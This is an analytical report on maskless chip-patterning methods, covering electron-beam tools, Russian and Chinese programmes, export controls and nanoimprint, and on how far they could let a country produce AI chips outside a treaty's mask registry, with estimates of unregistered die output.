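eASIC said that vias cover about 1% of the customised layer, compared with at least 30% for metal wiring, and that this made electron-beam machines about ten times as productive. The gain is smaller than the thirtyfold difference in area, presumably because loading, aligning and moving the beam also take time. The company designed the method for machines from Leica and Advantest that several chipmakers already owned, Design & Reuse reports. Customers who wanted larger volumes could order one via mask instead.

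Even the vias didn't fully determine what an eASIC chip did. EE Journal (2005) explains that the chip's logic sat in small programmable tables, which the user filled by loading a file. The article describes this as protection against theft, because someone copying the chip would need both the via pattern and the file. An inspector would also need both to determine the chip's function.

The MBX could realistically write a single sparse via layer. Based on the 2012 paper's figures for 45 nm features, 18 columns would write a layer with 1% coverage in 10 to 17 minutes per wafer, including handling. The vias would have to be in the upper wiring levels, where features are larger and alignment is less demanding.

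### A different code in every chip

Chip identities need even less writing. The tool gives each chip a small pattern of vias or metal that encodes a unique number. Lam recommends the lowest via layer and says in *Security Lithography* that the code doesn't make the chip larger or change how it works. Multibeam quotes up to 25 wafers per hour per chamber for this use, more than ten times its normal figure.

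Mapper had already shown the method on a commercial type of process. In 2018 CEA, the French research agency that runs CEA-Leti, announced that the FLX-1200 could mark each chip's wiring with its own security code on a 40 nm process. Leti said the code required one extra maskless lithography step and described the machine's throughput as "compatible with optical systems". The tool normally wrote one wafer per hour, so Leti's description is plausible only if the codes occupy a tiny part of the wafer.

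Writing an identity number into each chip could help a treaty. Inspectors could require a number in every AI chip, record it at the fab and later compare it with the chips in a data centre. It would be harder to change than a removable label or a number stored in software. But the fab would then have a legitimate reason to own a direct-write tool, which could write any other pattern just as easily. Inspectors would have to check what the tool wrote as well as whether the fab was allowed to have it.

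### Could a harmless design become an AI accelerator?

These methods all allow a chip to differ from its registered masks. The base layers, which form the transistors, limit how far it can differ. Later layers can connect the transistors in new ways but can't add any.

An AI accelerator consists largely of multipliers with memory close by, plus special circuits near its edges that exchange data with high-bandwidth memory and other processors. A small controller for a car has too few transistors to work as an accelerator, however a fab wires them. The chip in a large network switch is harder to rule out because it has billions of transistors, plenty of memory and fast external links.

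Even so, a fab would struggle to turn the switch chip into an accelerator. The lowest wiring levels have already joined its transistors into gates and larger blocks that direct network traffic. To build multipliers from the same transistors, the fab would have to rewrite most of those levels, which have the finest and densest patterns on the chip. Direct writing is slowest on these levels, and the MBX can't write them at all on a modern process. The new circuit would also be inefficient, because the designers chose and placed the transistors for another purpose. If the original chip had no interface for high-bandwidth memory, the fab couldn't add one by changing the wiring.

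Disguise is more plausible when the base layers already contain an accelerator. A fab could register a chip with most of its processor cores disconnected, then write a via layer that connects them. That layer could be sparse and fairly coarse, so tools now on sale could write it. An inspector who looked only at the registered wiring would see a weak chip, but the base masks would show many idle cores. Direct writing adds little to this risk, since a fuse or a software setting can also turn cores on.

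A modern gate array would be more flexible. A country could register a large array of general-purpose logic and memory, make the base wafers openly and store them, then write the final layer for an AI design. The resulting chips would need more silicon and electricity than a purpose-built accelerator to do the same work. If they needed three times as much silicon, the fab would have to process three times as many wafers. The scanners would do nearly all of that extra work, so a government with spare production capacity might accept the inefficiency. But a very large array with interfaces for high-bandwidth memory would look suspicious, and a sensible registry would classify it by the most powerful circuit it could be made into.

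A missing mask would sometimes reveal that a fab was avoiding the registry. If a process needs 80 patterned layers and the registered set has 79 masks, the fab must be patterning one layer in another way. A careful fab could avoid detection by registering a complete set for a permitted version of the chip and diverting only some wafers to the direct-write tool before the last via layer. Inspectors would then have to compare finished chips with the masks, because checking the masks alone would show nothing wrong.

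The easiest method for today's tools may be to join permitted chips together. Lam and MacWilliams propose connecting neighbouring chips while they are still on the wafer, using wires written across the gaps between them. Their early modelling suggests that data could pass between the chips almost as well as within one. A fab could use registered masks to print many small AI chips, each below a treaty's limit, then join them into a processor well above that limit. The chips would need suitable circuits at their edges, which inspectors could look for on the base masks. Limiting the total computing power a country produces could also remove the incentive, since joining chips adds nothing to that total.

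## Electron-beam programmes in Russia and China, and export controls

Russia and China have more reason than most countries to try direct writing. ASML is not allowed to sell EUV scanners to either of them, and sanctions stop Russia from buying Western scanners of any kind. Both countries have built electron-beam tools, but neither appears to make chips in volume with them, and both still rely on scanners and masks for that. Russia has two prototypes that write 150 nm features and a plan for a far faster machine. China's best-known tool comes from a university's quantum research institute.

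### A 150 nm tool in Zelenograd

The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center, in Moscow's chipmaking district, has built an electron-beam tool for chips with 150 nm features. It became public through a June 2026 tender to transport the prototypes, according to CNews' *В России создали суверенную установку электронно-лучевой литографии для выпуска чипов* (2026). The tool can write patterns directly on silicon and make photomasks.

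According to Frontier India's *Russia Quietly Finishes Its First 150 nm Lithography Machine*, two prototypes were midway through about four months of tests in July. Checks of image accuracy and overlay were to follow, and then the prototypes were to go to an undisclosed site about 2,000 km away. The article describes likely uses for such tools in research, defence and space projects that need dozens or hundreds of chips.

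Chips of this generation are nearly useless for advanced AI. The Chinese technology site Kuai Keji, in *俄罗斯造出150纳米光刻机* (2026), compares them to Intel's Pentium 4 from two decades ago. The 130 nm version of that processor had 55 million transistors on 146 square millimetres. At the same density, a chip the size of Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, would have about 300 million transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, more than 250 times as many, and each is faster and uses less energy.

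The tool may matter more as a mask writer. The same centre makes a scanner for 350 nm chips, and *Россия запускает литографы в серию* (Dexter, 2026), on the Russian site iXBT, reports that the first customer will receive one in December 2026. *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (www1.ru, 2026) says that production of a 130 nm scanner should begin in 2027. If that scanner shrinks its image fourfold, as most do, a 130 nm line on the wafer is 520 nm wide on the mask, which a 150 nm electron-beam tool could write comfortably. Russia would then have its own source of masks, and inspectors who watched only the customers of IMS and NuFlare would miss it.

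The scanner is also much faster. www1.ru (2026) reports that the 350 nm model processes a 200 mm wafer in 84 seconds, or 43 per hour, and has a basic price of just under 392 million roubles, roughly $5 million. A 1 µA electron beam would take 52 minutes to write half of such a wafer, even with a sensitive resist requiring 20 µC/cm². The Zelenograd centre hasn't published a speed or a beam current for its own tool.

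### The multi-cathode project

In August 2026 another Russian team announced a more ambitious machine, a multi-beam tool that would process a wafer in five minutes instead of two weeks, according to Anton Bely's Izvestia article *Выйти на платы* (2026). Dexter (2026), in *В России разработали многолучевой литограф, который в 3000 раз быстрее обычного*, gives the developers' full estimate as five to seven minutes, compared with one and a half to two weeks for a single-beam machine, which is the basis for the claimed 3,000-fold speedup.

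The Russian design uses an array of sharp tips on a single base, each a separate electron source, whereas Mapper and IMS split one source into many beams. Each tip has a radius of 1.5 to 2 nm, which concentrates the electric field enough for a modest voltage to pull electrons out. The developers expect the machine to be simpler and cheaper than its foreign rivals because it needs no optics to divide a beam.

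The arithmetic behind the claim is sound. At a dose of 100 µC/cm², writing the half-covered 300 mm wafer from the worked example in two weeks requires a current of about 0.03 µA, which is plausible for a single beam. Writing it in five to seven minutes requires 84 to 118 µA, which is five to seven times the current of Mapper's FLX-1200 and somewhat less than the 150 to 170 µA Mapper planned for its full machine. The resulting speed of 9 to 12 wafers per hour is about what Mapper promised but never reached.

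So far the team has only the electron source. TechRadar's *Russian startup claims five-minute wafer production* reports that engineers have built and tested this multi-cathode source, and that they will next build a complete machine around it. They still need to focus each beam, switch it on and off, supply it with data, and move and align the wafer beneath it. Mapper spent most of its time on these parts.

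The tips may make the dose uneven across the pattern, a problem Mapper mostly avoided because all its beams came from one source, so a change in its output affected them together. Separate tips differ slightly in shape, and their output flickers as stray gas molecules settle on them. If one tip emits 10% less than its neighbour, its part of the pattern gets 10% less dose unless the machine measures and corrects the difference. Sergey Sazonov of the National Technology Initiative, the state programme that supported the research, told Izvestia that the technology was promising but needed a lot more work.

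The developers expect a prototype in about three years, which Mapper's history suggests is optimistic. Mapper took seven years from its founding to produce a working test column, and about 15 to build a complete machine. The Russian announcement describes tests of the source but no written pattern. Funding is another risk. Sergey Varnavsky, an engineer quoted by TechRadar, warns that delays could let foreign technology pull further ahead, and CNews' *В России создана технология многолучевой литографии, которая увеличит производительность при выпуске чипов* (2026) raises the same concern.

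The project's stated range, from 350 nm down to a few nanometres, also calls for caution, because the developers don't say what feature size their figure of five to seven minutes applies to, and the finest patterns need the highest doses. They note that resolution depends heavily on the resist. *Perspectives of electron-beam and ion-beam lithography development in Russia*, a review of Russian-made resists, covers materials based on PMMA, an acrylic plastic that prints very fine features but typically needs a dose of several hundred µC/cm². At 500 µC/cm², the multi-cathode machine would take 25 to 35 minutes per wafer-layer. The review describes Russia's electron-beam processes as still "at the stage of demonstrators".

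### Rusnano and the Mapper plant in Moscow

Russia had a chance to get maskless electron-beam technology from Mapper, a Dutch company. In 2012 Rusnano, the Russian state technology fund, provided half of an €80 million investment in Mapper, according to Global Venturing, a magazine about corporate investors. Existing shareholders, including Arthur del Prado's investment company, provided the other half.

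Rusnano invested in Mapper on the condition that Mapper make some of its components in Russia. Silicon Semiconductor reported at the time that a new Russian plant would make the tiny silicon lenses that focus Mapper's beams, enough for 20 machines a year. It added that the investment would open up "cutting-edge technologies that had been closed to Russia before". Mapper assembled only two of its FLX-1200 machines before it went bankrupt.

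The Moscow plant, Mapper LLC, was finished in 2013 and began production the next year. It has about 1,500 square metres of clean rooms, works on 100 mm wafers and lists about 30 employees. The plan was to make simple spacers first, then lenses, and finally the parts that contain the beam-control electronics. Rusnano (2014) noted that some staff had returned to Russia after years at Western chip companies. The plant's technical director, Denis Shamiryan, had worked at imec and GlobalFoundries.

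ASML bought Mapper's intellectual property in 2019, but the Moscow plant stayed in business. It had been taking other customers' orders for microscopic mechanical parts since 2015, and in 2020 it was still making electron-optical components. Russia therefore kept a small factory with experience of one of the hardest parts of a multi-beam tool. A working machine also needs a stable electron source, a data system that can feed thousands of beams, and a precise stage. There is no public sign that the plant is working with the multi-cathode team.

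### The engineer who sent chip files to Russia

A criminal case in the Netherlands raised the possibility that Mapper's designs had reached Russia by another route. *Netherlands – prosecution of Russian national*, by the law firm Duane Morris, summarised reports that a Russian who had worked for both ASML and Mapper was accused of stealing documents, including microchip manuals, and passing them to recipients in Russia. The Dutch authorities banned him from the country for 20 years. According to the Dutch magazine Computable, the court heard at a pre-trial hearing that Dutch intelligence had reported contact between him and an officer of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

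In July 2025 the Rotterdam District Court sentenced the former ASML employee to three years in prison. Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025) lists the offences as computer intrusion and illegally providing technical assistance to Russia. Tom's Hardware's *Ex-ASML employee sentenced to three years' imprisonment for sharing company secrets* reports that prosecutors had asked for four years, but there was no proof that he had acted for money.

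The court found that he had shared files through Google Drive and Telegram between January 2023 and August 2024 (Duane Morris, *Netherlands – two sanctions judgments*, 2025), but acquitted him of carrying similar files to Russia on USB sticks. According to Bulin's *A man who shared technological information with Russians was convicted*, the files included information for setting up chip production lines, and he had accessed his employers' systems without permission for more than four years.

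Reports of the verdict mention files from ASML and the chipmaker NXP, but none from Mapper, so the case is weak evidence that Russia has design documents for a direct-write tool. The court called the age of the files irrelevant, because outdated information can be very valuable to a country that is much further behind. That reasoning would also apply to Mapper's documents, which date from 2018 at the latest but describe a machine that nobody in Russia has publicly matched.

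### China's research machines

Zhejiang University in Hangzhou announced an electron-beam tool called Xizhi in August 2025. It can reportedly draw lines 8 nm wide, about as fine as the best EUV scanners can print, and place them to within 0.6 nm. The university's quantum institute developed it for work on quantum chips, where researchers change their designs often and need few copies. Export controls had made comparable foreign machines hard for Chinese laboratories to buy.

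Xizhi has the same limits as other single-beam machines. Research machines commonly write their finest lines with a beam current of about a nanoampere, a thousandth of the current in the worked example. At that current, writing the example's half-covered wafer would take more than a year. A higher current would speed up coarser patterns, but each layer would still take days.

No public evidence shows a Chinese fab using direct writing for production, with Xizhi or any other tool. The Prog.World history of Mapper says some believe that organisations in China are working on Mapper's technology, but it cites no source and names no organisation. A secret programme is possible, and China has more money and chip engineers than Russia to put into one. But China has less need of one, since its fabs already own many DUV scanners and can make AI chips with them.

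### Which tools need an export licence

Most advanced industrial countries base their export controls on a list they agree on through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states. The US Commerce Control List and Annex I of the EU's dual-use regulation both include that list's criteria for electron-beam tools, as entry 3B001.f. A tool is listed if it meets either condition in its column. The error figures are the mean plus three standard deviations.

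| | Direct-write tools | Mask writers |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 15 nm or smaller | Smaller than 65 nm, with a placement error below 17 nm |
| Overlay error | Below 27 nm | Below 23 nm for a second layer on the mask |

Whether a production tool is on the control list depends mostly on the overlay condition. Multibeam's MBX can't write lines as fine as 15 nm, but its overlay error of about 15 nm puts it on the list. Xizhi's foreign equivalents are on the list because of their narrow beams. The Zelenograd tool might not be on the list. If its overlay error is about 30% of its feature size, as Multibeam's is, the error would be 45 nm, well above the limit.

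By the same rule of thumb, an overlay error of 27 nm suits features of about 90 nm. A tool just outside the list therefore couldn't write the fine layers of a modern AI chip, but it could do some of the jobs that would undermine a mask registry. A direct-write tool designed only to connect small permitted chips, or to write one late via layer, works on much coarser features, so its specifications might not trigger a licence requirement.

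The list also has no threshold for writing speed. It covers a laboratory machine with a 5 nm beam even if that machine needs months to write a wafer, but not a tool with a hundred times the current and looser alignment. That makes sense if the aim is to keep the finest technology from a rival. It is less useful for a treaty that limits the number of AI chips, because beam current largely determines how many chips a tool can make.

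Separate rules fill part of this gap. The United States requires a licence for much wider categories of goods when the exporter knows they are for an advanced chip fab in China. Since 2022, the US and the EU have also banned exports of nearly all chipmaking equipment to Russia, whether or not it is on the shared list. Changing that list is difficult because Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia, unlike China, is a member.

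### What licences leave out

An application for an export licence normally names the seller, the buyer, the machine and its intended use. Governments that license exports of direct-write tools therefore hold a partial record of who owns them. The record is split among national authorities, which treat most of it as confidential, but they could be asked to combine it under a treaty.

Sales within a country don't appear in the export-licence record. SkyWater's Multibeam tool went from California to Minnesota, and SecureFoundry keeps its machines in the United States, so neither company's installation needed an export licence. The record also doesn't reliably cover tools outside the technical limits, or machines that change owners within a country after delivery. Files can cross a border without a licence, as the Dutch case showed. Prosecutors there relied on sanctions law instead of export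 controls, which a lawyer quoted in the trade journal WorldECR (2025) attributed to technical features of Dutch criminal law.

Tools that a country builds for itself leave no licence record. Imports of parts might give some warning. Kuai Keji lists precision laser interferometers, which can track a wafer stage's position, among the components Russia lacks. But a country needs fewer such imports as its own suppliers improve. The Zelenograd prototypes will travel 2,000 km without crossing a border. Outsiders know about the journey only because of a public tender, and a government that wanted to hide a direct-write tool could move it without one.

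## Other patterning methods and whether they avoid masks

Electron beams are one of several ways to pattern a wafer without a photomask. Another method would threaten a mask registry only if it needed no reusable master and could pattern an advanced chip at a useful speed. Inspectors could register a reusable master, such as a template or stencil, much as they would a mask. None of the methods in the table is known to meet both conditions, although writing with light comes close on coarse layers.

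| Method | How it makes the pattern | Reusable master |
|---|---|---|
| Laser or micromirror writing | A computer steers or switches light | None |
| Scanning-probe writing | A sharp tip alters the surface almost atom by atom | None |
| Nanoimprint | A machine presses a template into soft resist | The template |
| Diffuse electron projection | Electrons flood a wafer stamped with a gold pattern | The mould for the stamp |
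| Atom-beam lithography | Helium atoms pass through holes in a thin plate | The plate |
| X-ray lithography | X-rays pass through a mask | The mask, at least in the conventional form |

### Writing with light

A laser writer sweeps focused spots across the resist and switches them on and off, much as an electron-beam tool does. A micromirror system works more like a digital projector, with thousands or millions of tiny mirrors that each send light either through a lens to the wafer or away from it. The tool exposes one small patch, moves the wafer, resets the mirrors and exposes the next. Neither type needs a vacuum, and brighter light doesn't blur the way a brighter electron beam does.

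Packaging companies such as Deca already use lasers to draw the wiring between chips. Direct writing suits this work because chips shift slightly during placement, and software can redraw the wiring to match their actual positions.

Diffraction, the spreading of light waves, limits how fine the pattern can be:

half-pitch = *k*₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens accepts. The factor *k*₁ depends on the process and can't fall below 0.25 for dense lines in a single exposure. *Diffraction-limit-breaking digital projection lithography via multi-exposure strategies for high-density nanopatterning* explains that a micromirror tool's lens filters out the finest detail and that poor focus distorts the rest.

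A research tool at Jinan University in China, described by Zhao, Liang and colleagues in *Digital phase-shift mask projection lithography enabling sub-diffraction-limit resolution for dense nanoscale patterning*, gets fairly close to the limit. It uses two programmable light modulators to control the brightness and phase of each pixel's light. When neighbouring pixels are half a cycle apart, their light cancels where it overlaps and leaves a sharp dark boundary. Some photomasks use the same effect, but here the "mask" exists only as settings on the modulators.

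According to AZoNano's *Researchers Integrate Phase Shift Mask Principles Into Programmable Maskless Lithography* (2026), the tool uses a 517 nm green laser and a lens with a numerical aperture of 1.4. It wrote lines about 60 nm wide. For dense patterns, it reached a half-pitch of about 118 nm in one exposure and 79 nm in two. The team also wrote a chip's metal wiring layout with spacings below 300 nm.

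That is far too coarse for the lowest wiring levels of an AI processor. Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, give the pitch of TSMC's finest wiring as 23 nm, a half-pitch of 11.5 nm. The Jinan tool would have to improve about sevenfold even with two exposures.

Shorter wavelengths would allow finer features. A direct-write tool with the 193 nm light and lens of an immersion scanner could in principle match the scanner's 38 nm resolution, but it would be slow. A 300 mm wafer contains about 49 trillion squares 38 nm wide. An array of two million mirrors switching 10,000 times a second would take about 41 minutes to cover them, and longer if it used smaller pixels to place edges accurately. Using several arrays side by side could shorten this, but no such machine appears to be on sale.

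Optical direct writing therefore avoids masks but is unsuitable for an advanced chip's finest layers. It could still undermine a registry by writing coarser features, such as a late via layer or the wires that join small permitted chips into a larger processor. Packaging plants have ordinary reasons to own such tools, and inspectors who looked only for electron-beam tools would miss them.

### Writing atom by atom

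A scanning probe is a needle so sharp that only the last few atoms of its tip interact with the surface. Zyvex Labs, a Texas company, uses one to write on silicon covered with a single layer of hydrogen atoms. Electrons from the tip knock hydrogen off at chosen places, and later steps can add material to the exposed silicon.

Scanning probe lithography is the finest method of direct writing and also the slowest. *Advanced scanning probe lithography* (2015), a review of the field, reports that throughput follows Tennant's law and that work at the atomic scale is too slow for most applications. According to Zyvex Labs' *Atomically-Precise Nano-Imprint Lithography*, when the tip sweeps back and forth over the whole area, edges can become ragged above 400 nm per second because the tip travels about a pixel's width while it switches on or off. Faster switching lets the tip write at 1 to 2 µm per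 second.

A tip that moved at 2 µm per second and patterned a strip 10 nm wide would take about 112,000 years to cover a 300 mm wafer. The 10 nm width is generous, because a tool working with atomic precision would pattern a much narrower strip. Patterning one wafer layer per hour would take nearly a billion tips working at once.

Zyvex Labs expects that a very large array of tips could match or exceed electron-beam tools, including multi-beam mask writers. The company proposes using the tips to make nanoimprint templates, which is less demanding than writing wafers because each pattern has to be written only once. On the same assumptions, a million tips could write a template for a full exposure field in about 12 hours.

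### Pressing a pattern into resist

Nanoimprint uses a template, a plate with the circuit pattern carved into its surface. The machine presses the template into soft resist, hardens the resist and pulls the template away. Nanoimprint often appears in lists of maskless methods because it needs no photomask or scanner, but every chip made this way depends on a template that inspectors could register.

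Canon's FPA-1200NZ2C, launched in 2023, is the best-known nanoimprint machine for chipmaking. It deposits droplets of resist and presses a template into them one field at a time. Huxiu's *深圳光芯片公司接收国产纳米压印设备 单片成本仅为DUV十分之一* (2026) reports an overlay error of 1.8 nm, close to Burn Lin's figure for the 7 nm generation, and costs 43–59% below those of EUV. The Japanese mask maker DNP has developed templates with lines 10 nm wide and plans to mass-produce them in 2027.

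Memory makers have shown the most interest in nanoimprint. They can tolerate more defects than logic makers because a memory chip can replace faulty cells with spare ones. Samsung reportedly used nanoimprint for flash memory in 2020, and SK hynix and Micron have been evaluating it. Huxiu describes its use for advanced logic as still exploratory. A logic chip needs dozens of precisely aligned layers, whereas nanoimprint suits products with fewer than about ten. The template also wears out because it touches the wafer, and manufacturers can't yet predict how long one will last.

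In June 2026 the Chinese company Prinano announced that it had delivered a machine for a less demanding application, making optical chips, to a manufacturer in Shenzhen. These chips handle light signals for communications and sensors. *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography* (Uko, 2026) reports that the process patterned 8-inch wafers without conventional optical lithography and that Prinano says it cuts costs by 90%.

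Prinano's machine uses gas pressure to press the template onto the whole wafer at once. According to ifeng's *完全绕开ASML深紫外光刻路线！国产真空气压式晶圆级纳米压印光刻机成本降至DUV 1/10* (2026), the machine keeps the pressure uniform to within 0.5% and can print lines narrower than 10 nm. One template can carry structures from tens of nanometres to several micrometres across, which would otherwise take several exposures.

The announcement is weak evidence that China can make AI chips this way. ifeng points out that Prinano has not published its yield, shipments or independent test results. Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, describes a debate over the method's value for large volumes and for non-optical chips. A processor also needs accurate alignment between layers, as well as fine lines. A machine that presses a whole wafer at once can't correct the alignment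 of each field separately, which matters much more when a chip has many fine layers.

Even so, nanoimprint could be a better way than direct writing to evade a registry. A template's pattern is the same size as the chip's, so writing it takes as long as writing one field directly on a wafer, or about 38 minutes per layer in the earlier comparison with mask writers. The template can then print more fields without further writing. Nanoimprint also needs no scanner, so it would suit a government that has none.

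The 38 minutes is optimistic for the finest layers because the writer has to draw a template's features at their final size, which also makes the template harder to inspect and repair.

Templates are also easier to copy than photomasks. A manufacturer can make working copies by pressing a master template into fresh plates, without using an electron-beam writer again. The writer's records would show only the master, so a registry extended to templates would also have to cover the machines that make the copies.

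### Flooding the wafer with electrons

Researchers at Peking University have proposed diffuse electron projection, a much faster way to pattern wafers with electrons. They claim a resolution of 4 nm and a speed of 15 four-inch wafers per hour. But the method relies on a mask, according to the supplementary notes to *High-Throughput Diffuse Electron Projection Lithography* by Wu, Li and colleagues.

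The mask is a single layer of gold nanoparticles, which assemble into a regular sheet on a liquid surface within five seconds. A patterned rubber stamp picks them up and prints them onto the resist, which takes about a minute at 100°C. The wafer then moves at constant speed under a broad shower of electrons, and the gold shields the resist beneath it. Each wafer uses up a gold mask, but the stamps come from a reusable hard master, made by electron-beam or ultraviolet lithography, which a registry could cover.

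The approach avoids the limit on beam current because it doesn't have to focus the electrons. Exposing a four-inch wafer in four minutes at 100 µC/cm² takes about 33 µA. Wu and colleagues measured more than 600,000 µA from their emitter, although they collected it on a metal plate in a vacuum. In the lithography machine, many electrons are lost crossing a thin membrane and several millimetres of air to reach the wafer.

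The 4 nm figure is of little use for judging what circuits the method could make. It probably describes the gaps between neighbouring gold particles, which pack into a hexagonal array and can't follow an arbitrary design. The patterns on the stamps are much coarser, and the smaller of two examples consists of circles 240 nm across. The gold also blocks electrons only partially. In the team's simulations, a 20 nm film let through 54% of electrons with an energy of 5 keV.

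The claimed speed equals about 1.7 wafers per hour on 300 mm wafers, which would be enough for some concealed production if the rest of the process worked. However, the test machine moves the wafer by motor in only one direction, and an operator sets the other two axes by hand, so it is far from able to align dozens of layers to within a few nanometres. Fabs also keep gold away from transistors because gold diffuses into silicon and spoils the transistors.

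### Atom beams

Lace Lithography, a Norwegian company, wants to replace light with a beam of helium atoms. Atoms also behave as waves, but their wavelengths are so short that diffraction hardly limits resolution. The atoms carry stored energy that they release when they reach the resist. Cherney and Nellis reported for Reuters in March 2026 that Lace had raised $40 million and hoped to have a test tool in a pilot fab around 2029. Its chief executive, Bodil Holst, says the method could make features a tenth of the size now possible.

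Lace Lithography's helium atom method uses a mask, a thin plate with holes that the atoms pass through. In the simpler version, the plate sits just above the wafer and casts a shadow. In the other, the atoms spread out after the holes and overlap to form the pattern, as light does in a hologram. eeNews Europe's *Lace Lithography uses atoms to go beyond EUVL* wrongly calls the method "direct maskless patterning", but the EU research project behind the company's work is titled *Dispersion force masked-based helium atom lithography*.

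The results so far are coarser than those of an immersion scanner. *Lace Lithography Replaces EUV Lithography With 10x Smaller Atom Beams* quotes the company's February 2026 conference abstract, which reports holes 50 nm wide at a half-pitch of 100 nm and lines at a half-pitch of 50 nm. The claim of atomic resolution comes from theory and simulated mask designs. An earlier EU project, Nanolace, aimed for 1 nm but did not reach its lithography goals, according to CORDIS's *Mask Based Lithography for Fast, Large Scale Pattern Generation with Nanometer Resolution*. The project produced masks with 25 nm holes spaced 50 nm apart. Van Gerven (2026), in *Lace snags €40M for beyond-EUV litho*, does not expect commercial machines until the next decade.

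Inspectors could count these plates, but the hologram type would be hard to read because its holes don't resemble the circuit. An inspector would have to calculate the pattern they form. Lace uses AI to solve the reverse problem, finding holes that produce a given pattern.

At least one government already treats the technology as sensitive. In August 2026 Britain issued a final order on Lace's acquisition of atom-beam patent applications from the University of Birmingham, according to the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how for intellectual property* (2026). Such orders can block a deal or impose conditions on it.

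### X-rays

X-ray lithography is about fifty years old, and IBM built chips with it in the 1990s. IEEE's *X-ray lithography* describes the conventional form, in which X-rays transfer the circuit pattern from a mask to the wafer. A registry could treat those masks like any others.

Substrate, a Californian start-up, has revived the idea but keeps its machine's design secret. It has shown 12 nm lines and claims an overlay error of at most 1.6 nm. Patel and colleagues, whose firm SemiAnalysis has worked with Substrate since 2022, find the images promising but say evidence is scarce. They note that ASML's newest EUV machines achieve an overlay error of about 0.9 nm. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, is more sceptical of the publicity for a company that had no product for sale.

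Substrate has not said whether its tool uses masks, but it probably does. The company says the tool can print every layer of an advanced chip at high throughput. Without a mask, the tool would need a programmable device that could control X-rays at tens or hundreds of terabits per second, and nobody has publicly shown one. A mask is a much simpler way to supply that much pattern detail.

Substrate's business plan could cause inspectors more trouble than its X-ray technology. The company intends to run the machines in its own fabs instead of selling them, so it might also make its own masks, which would leave no orders or deliveries to trace. But its X-rays will come from a particle accelerator, according to heise's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC*, and a plant built around one would be hard to hide.

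Another start-up, xLight, also plans to use an accelerator, but only to supply light to existing EUV scanners. One source could serve up to 20 scanners, which would still need a mask for every layer.

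## How many unregistered AI chips direct writing could make

On favourable assumptions, a direct-write tool that processes one wafer per hour (wph), the stated speed of Mapper's FLX-1200, could pattern about 3,000 large AI dies a year. That would be a serious breach of a treaty that restricts clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100s. It would add very little to a leading AI developer's computing power, since the largest AI data centres are now equivalent to about a million H100s.

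### The estimate

A year's output is

good dies = tools × productive hours ÷ (written layers × hours per wafer-layer) × dies per wafer × yield

Dividing the hours by the time each wafer needs gives the number of finished wafers. Multiplying that by the number of dies per wafer and by the yield, which is the share of dies that work, gives the number of working dies.

The starting values are 6,132 productive hours a year, 60 written layers per wafer, 60 large dies per wafer and a yield of 50%. A tool running at 1 wph then finishes about 102 wafers a year, which hold 6,132 dies, of which 3,066 work. Because the number of layers equals the number of dies per wafer, the tool in effect writes one die per productive hour.

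| Tool | Speed | Wafers per year | Good dies per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1 µA column | 9.8 hours per wafer-layer | 10 | 310 |
| Mapper's FLX-1200, as specified | 1 wph | 102 | 3,070 |
| Mapper's planned full machine | 10 wph | 1,022 | 30,700 |
| A tool as fast as a scanner | 200 wph | 20,440 | 613,000 |

Existing hardware could plausibly reach only the speeds in the first two rows. The 9.8-hour figure comes from the write-time formula, assuming a half-covered wafer and a dose of 100 µC/cm².

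### Checking the starting values

We assume that a direct-write machine is productive for 70% of the year, which is reasonable for a finished product. ASML's immersion scanners have averaged 250 wafers per hour over a full day, about 85% of a current model's rated speed. A prototype with thousands of beams would probably be productive for less than 70% of the year.

Sixty layers falls between two published counts. *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (2019) gives about fifty rounds of lithography for a modern chip. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report on China's chipmaking for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) give more than 80 rounds for a 7 nm chip and say that a DUV scanner has to expose the dozen or so finest layers two to four times each. If the 80 rounds include those repeats, writing each of these layers in one pass would remove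 12 to 36 rounds and leave 44 to 68.

A 300 mm wafer holds about 60 whole dies of 850 square millimetres, roughly the largest a scanner can print. The wafer has the area of about 83 such dies, but its round edge cuts through many of them.

Yield is the least certain of the four values. Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20% for the 5 nm process at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Defects spoil large dies far more often than small ones. In an example from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, a process that yields 70% on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would yield only 12% on an 800-square-millimetre die. To yield 50% on the larger die, the process would need to have about a third as many defects per square centimetre as in that example.

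A producer could reduce this loss by making smaller dies and joining them in one package. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, dies of 400 square millimetres would yield about 35%. A wafer would hold around 143 of them, and about 50 would work, enough for 25 two-die processors. The same wafer would give only seven good dies of 800 square millimetres. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, seems to have followed this reasoning with its Ascend 950, which uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, while its predecessor used two of about 665.

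### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from one tool at 1 wph, with its 3,070 good dies, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Unfavourable value | Dies per year | Favourable value | Dies per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9.8 hours per wafer-layer | 310 | 200 wph | 613,000 |
| Written layers | 100 | 1,840 | 1 | 184,000 |
| Yield | 12% | 740 | 70% | 4,290 |
| Productive hours | 4,380 | 2,190 | 7,884 | 3,940 |

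Writing speed affects output far more than layers, yield and hours combined. If the tool has to write the whole chip, in 50 to 100 layers, the worst values for those three factors give about 315 dies a year and the best give about 6,600. That is a 21-fold range, while the speeds in the table differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. An analyst therefore needs a tool's real speed on a dense layer to estimate its output, and could estimate it fairly well from that speed alone.

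Adding tools also raises output, but only in proportion to their number. If a government could convert 50 multi-beam mask writers, about as many as IMS had in the field in 2023, and each wrote a wafer-layer in 9.8 hours, together they would make fewer than 16,000 dies a year.

The number of written layers has a large effect only when scanners print most of the chip. Multibeam's MBX could probably write one sparse via layer in 10 to 17 minutes per wafer, so a single machine could finish between 650,000 and 1.1 million good dies a year, more than the hypothetical tool that matches a scanner's speed. That figure counts chips the machine could alter rather than make, because scanners would still print the base layers from masks.

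### Why real output would be lower

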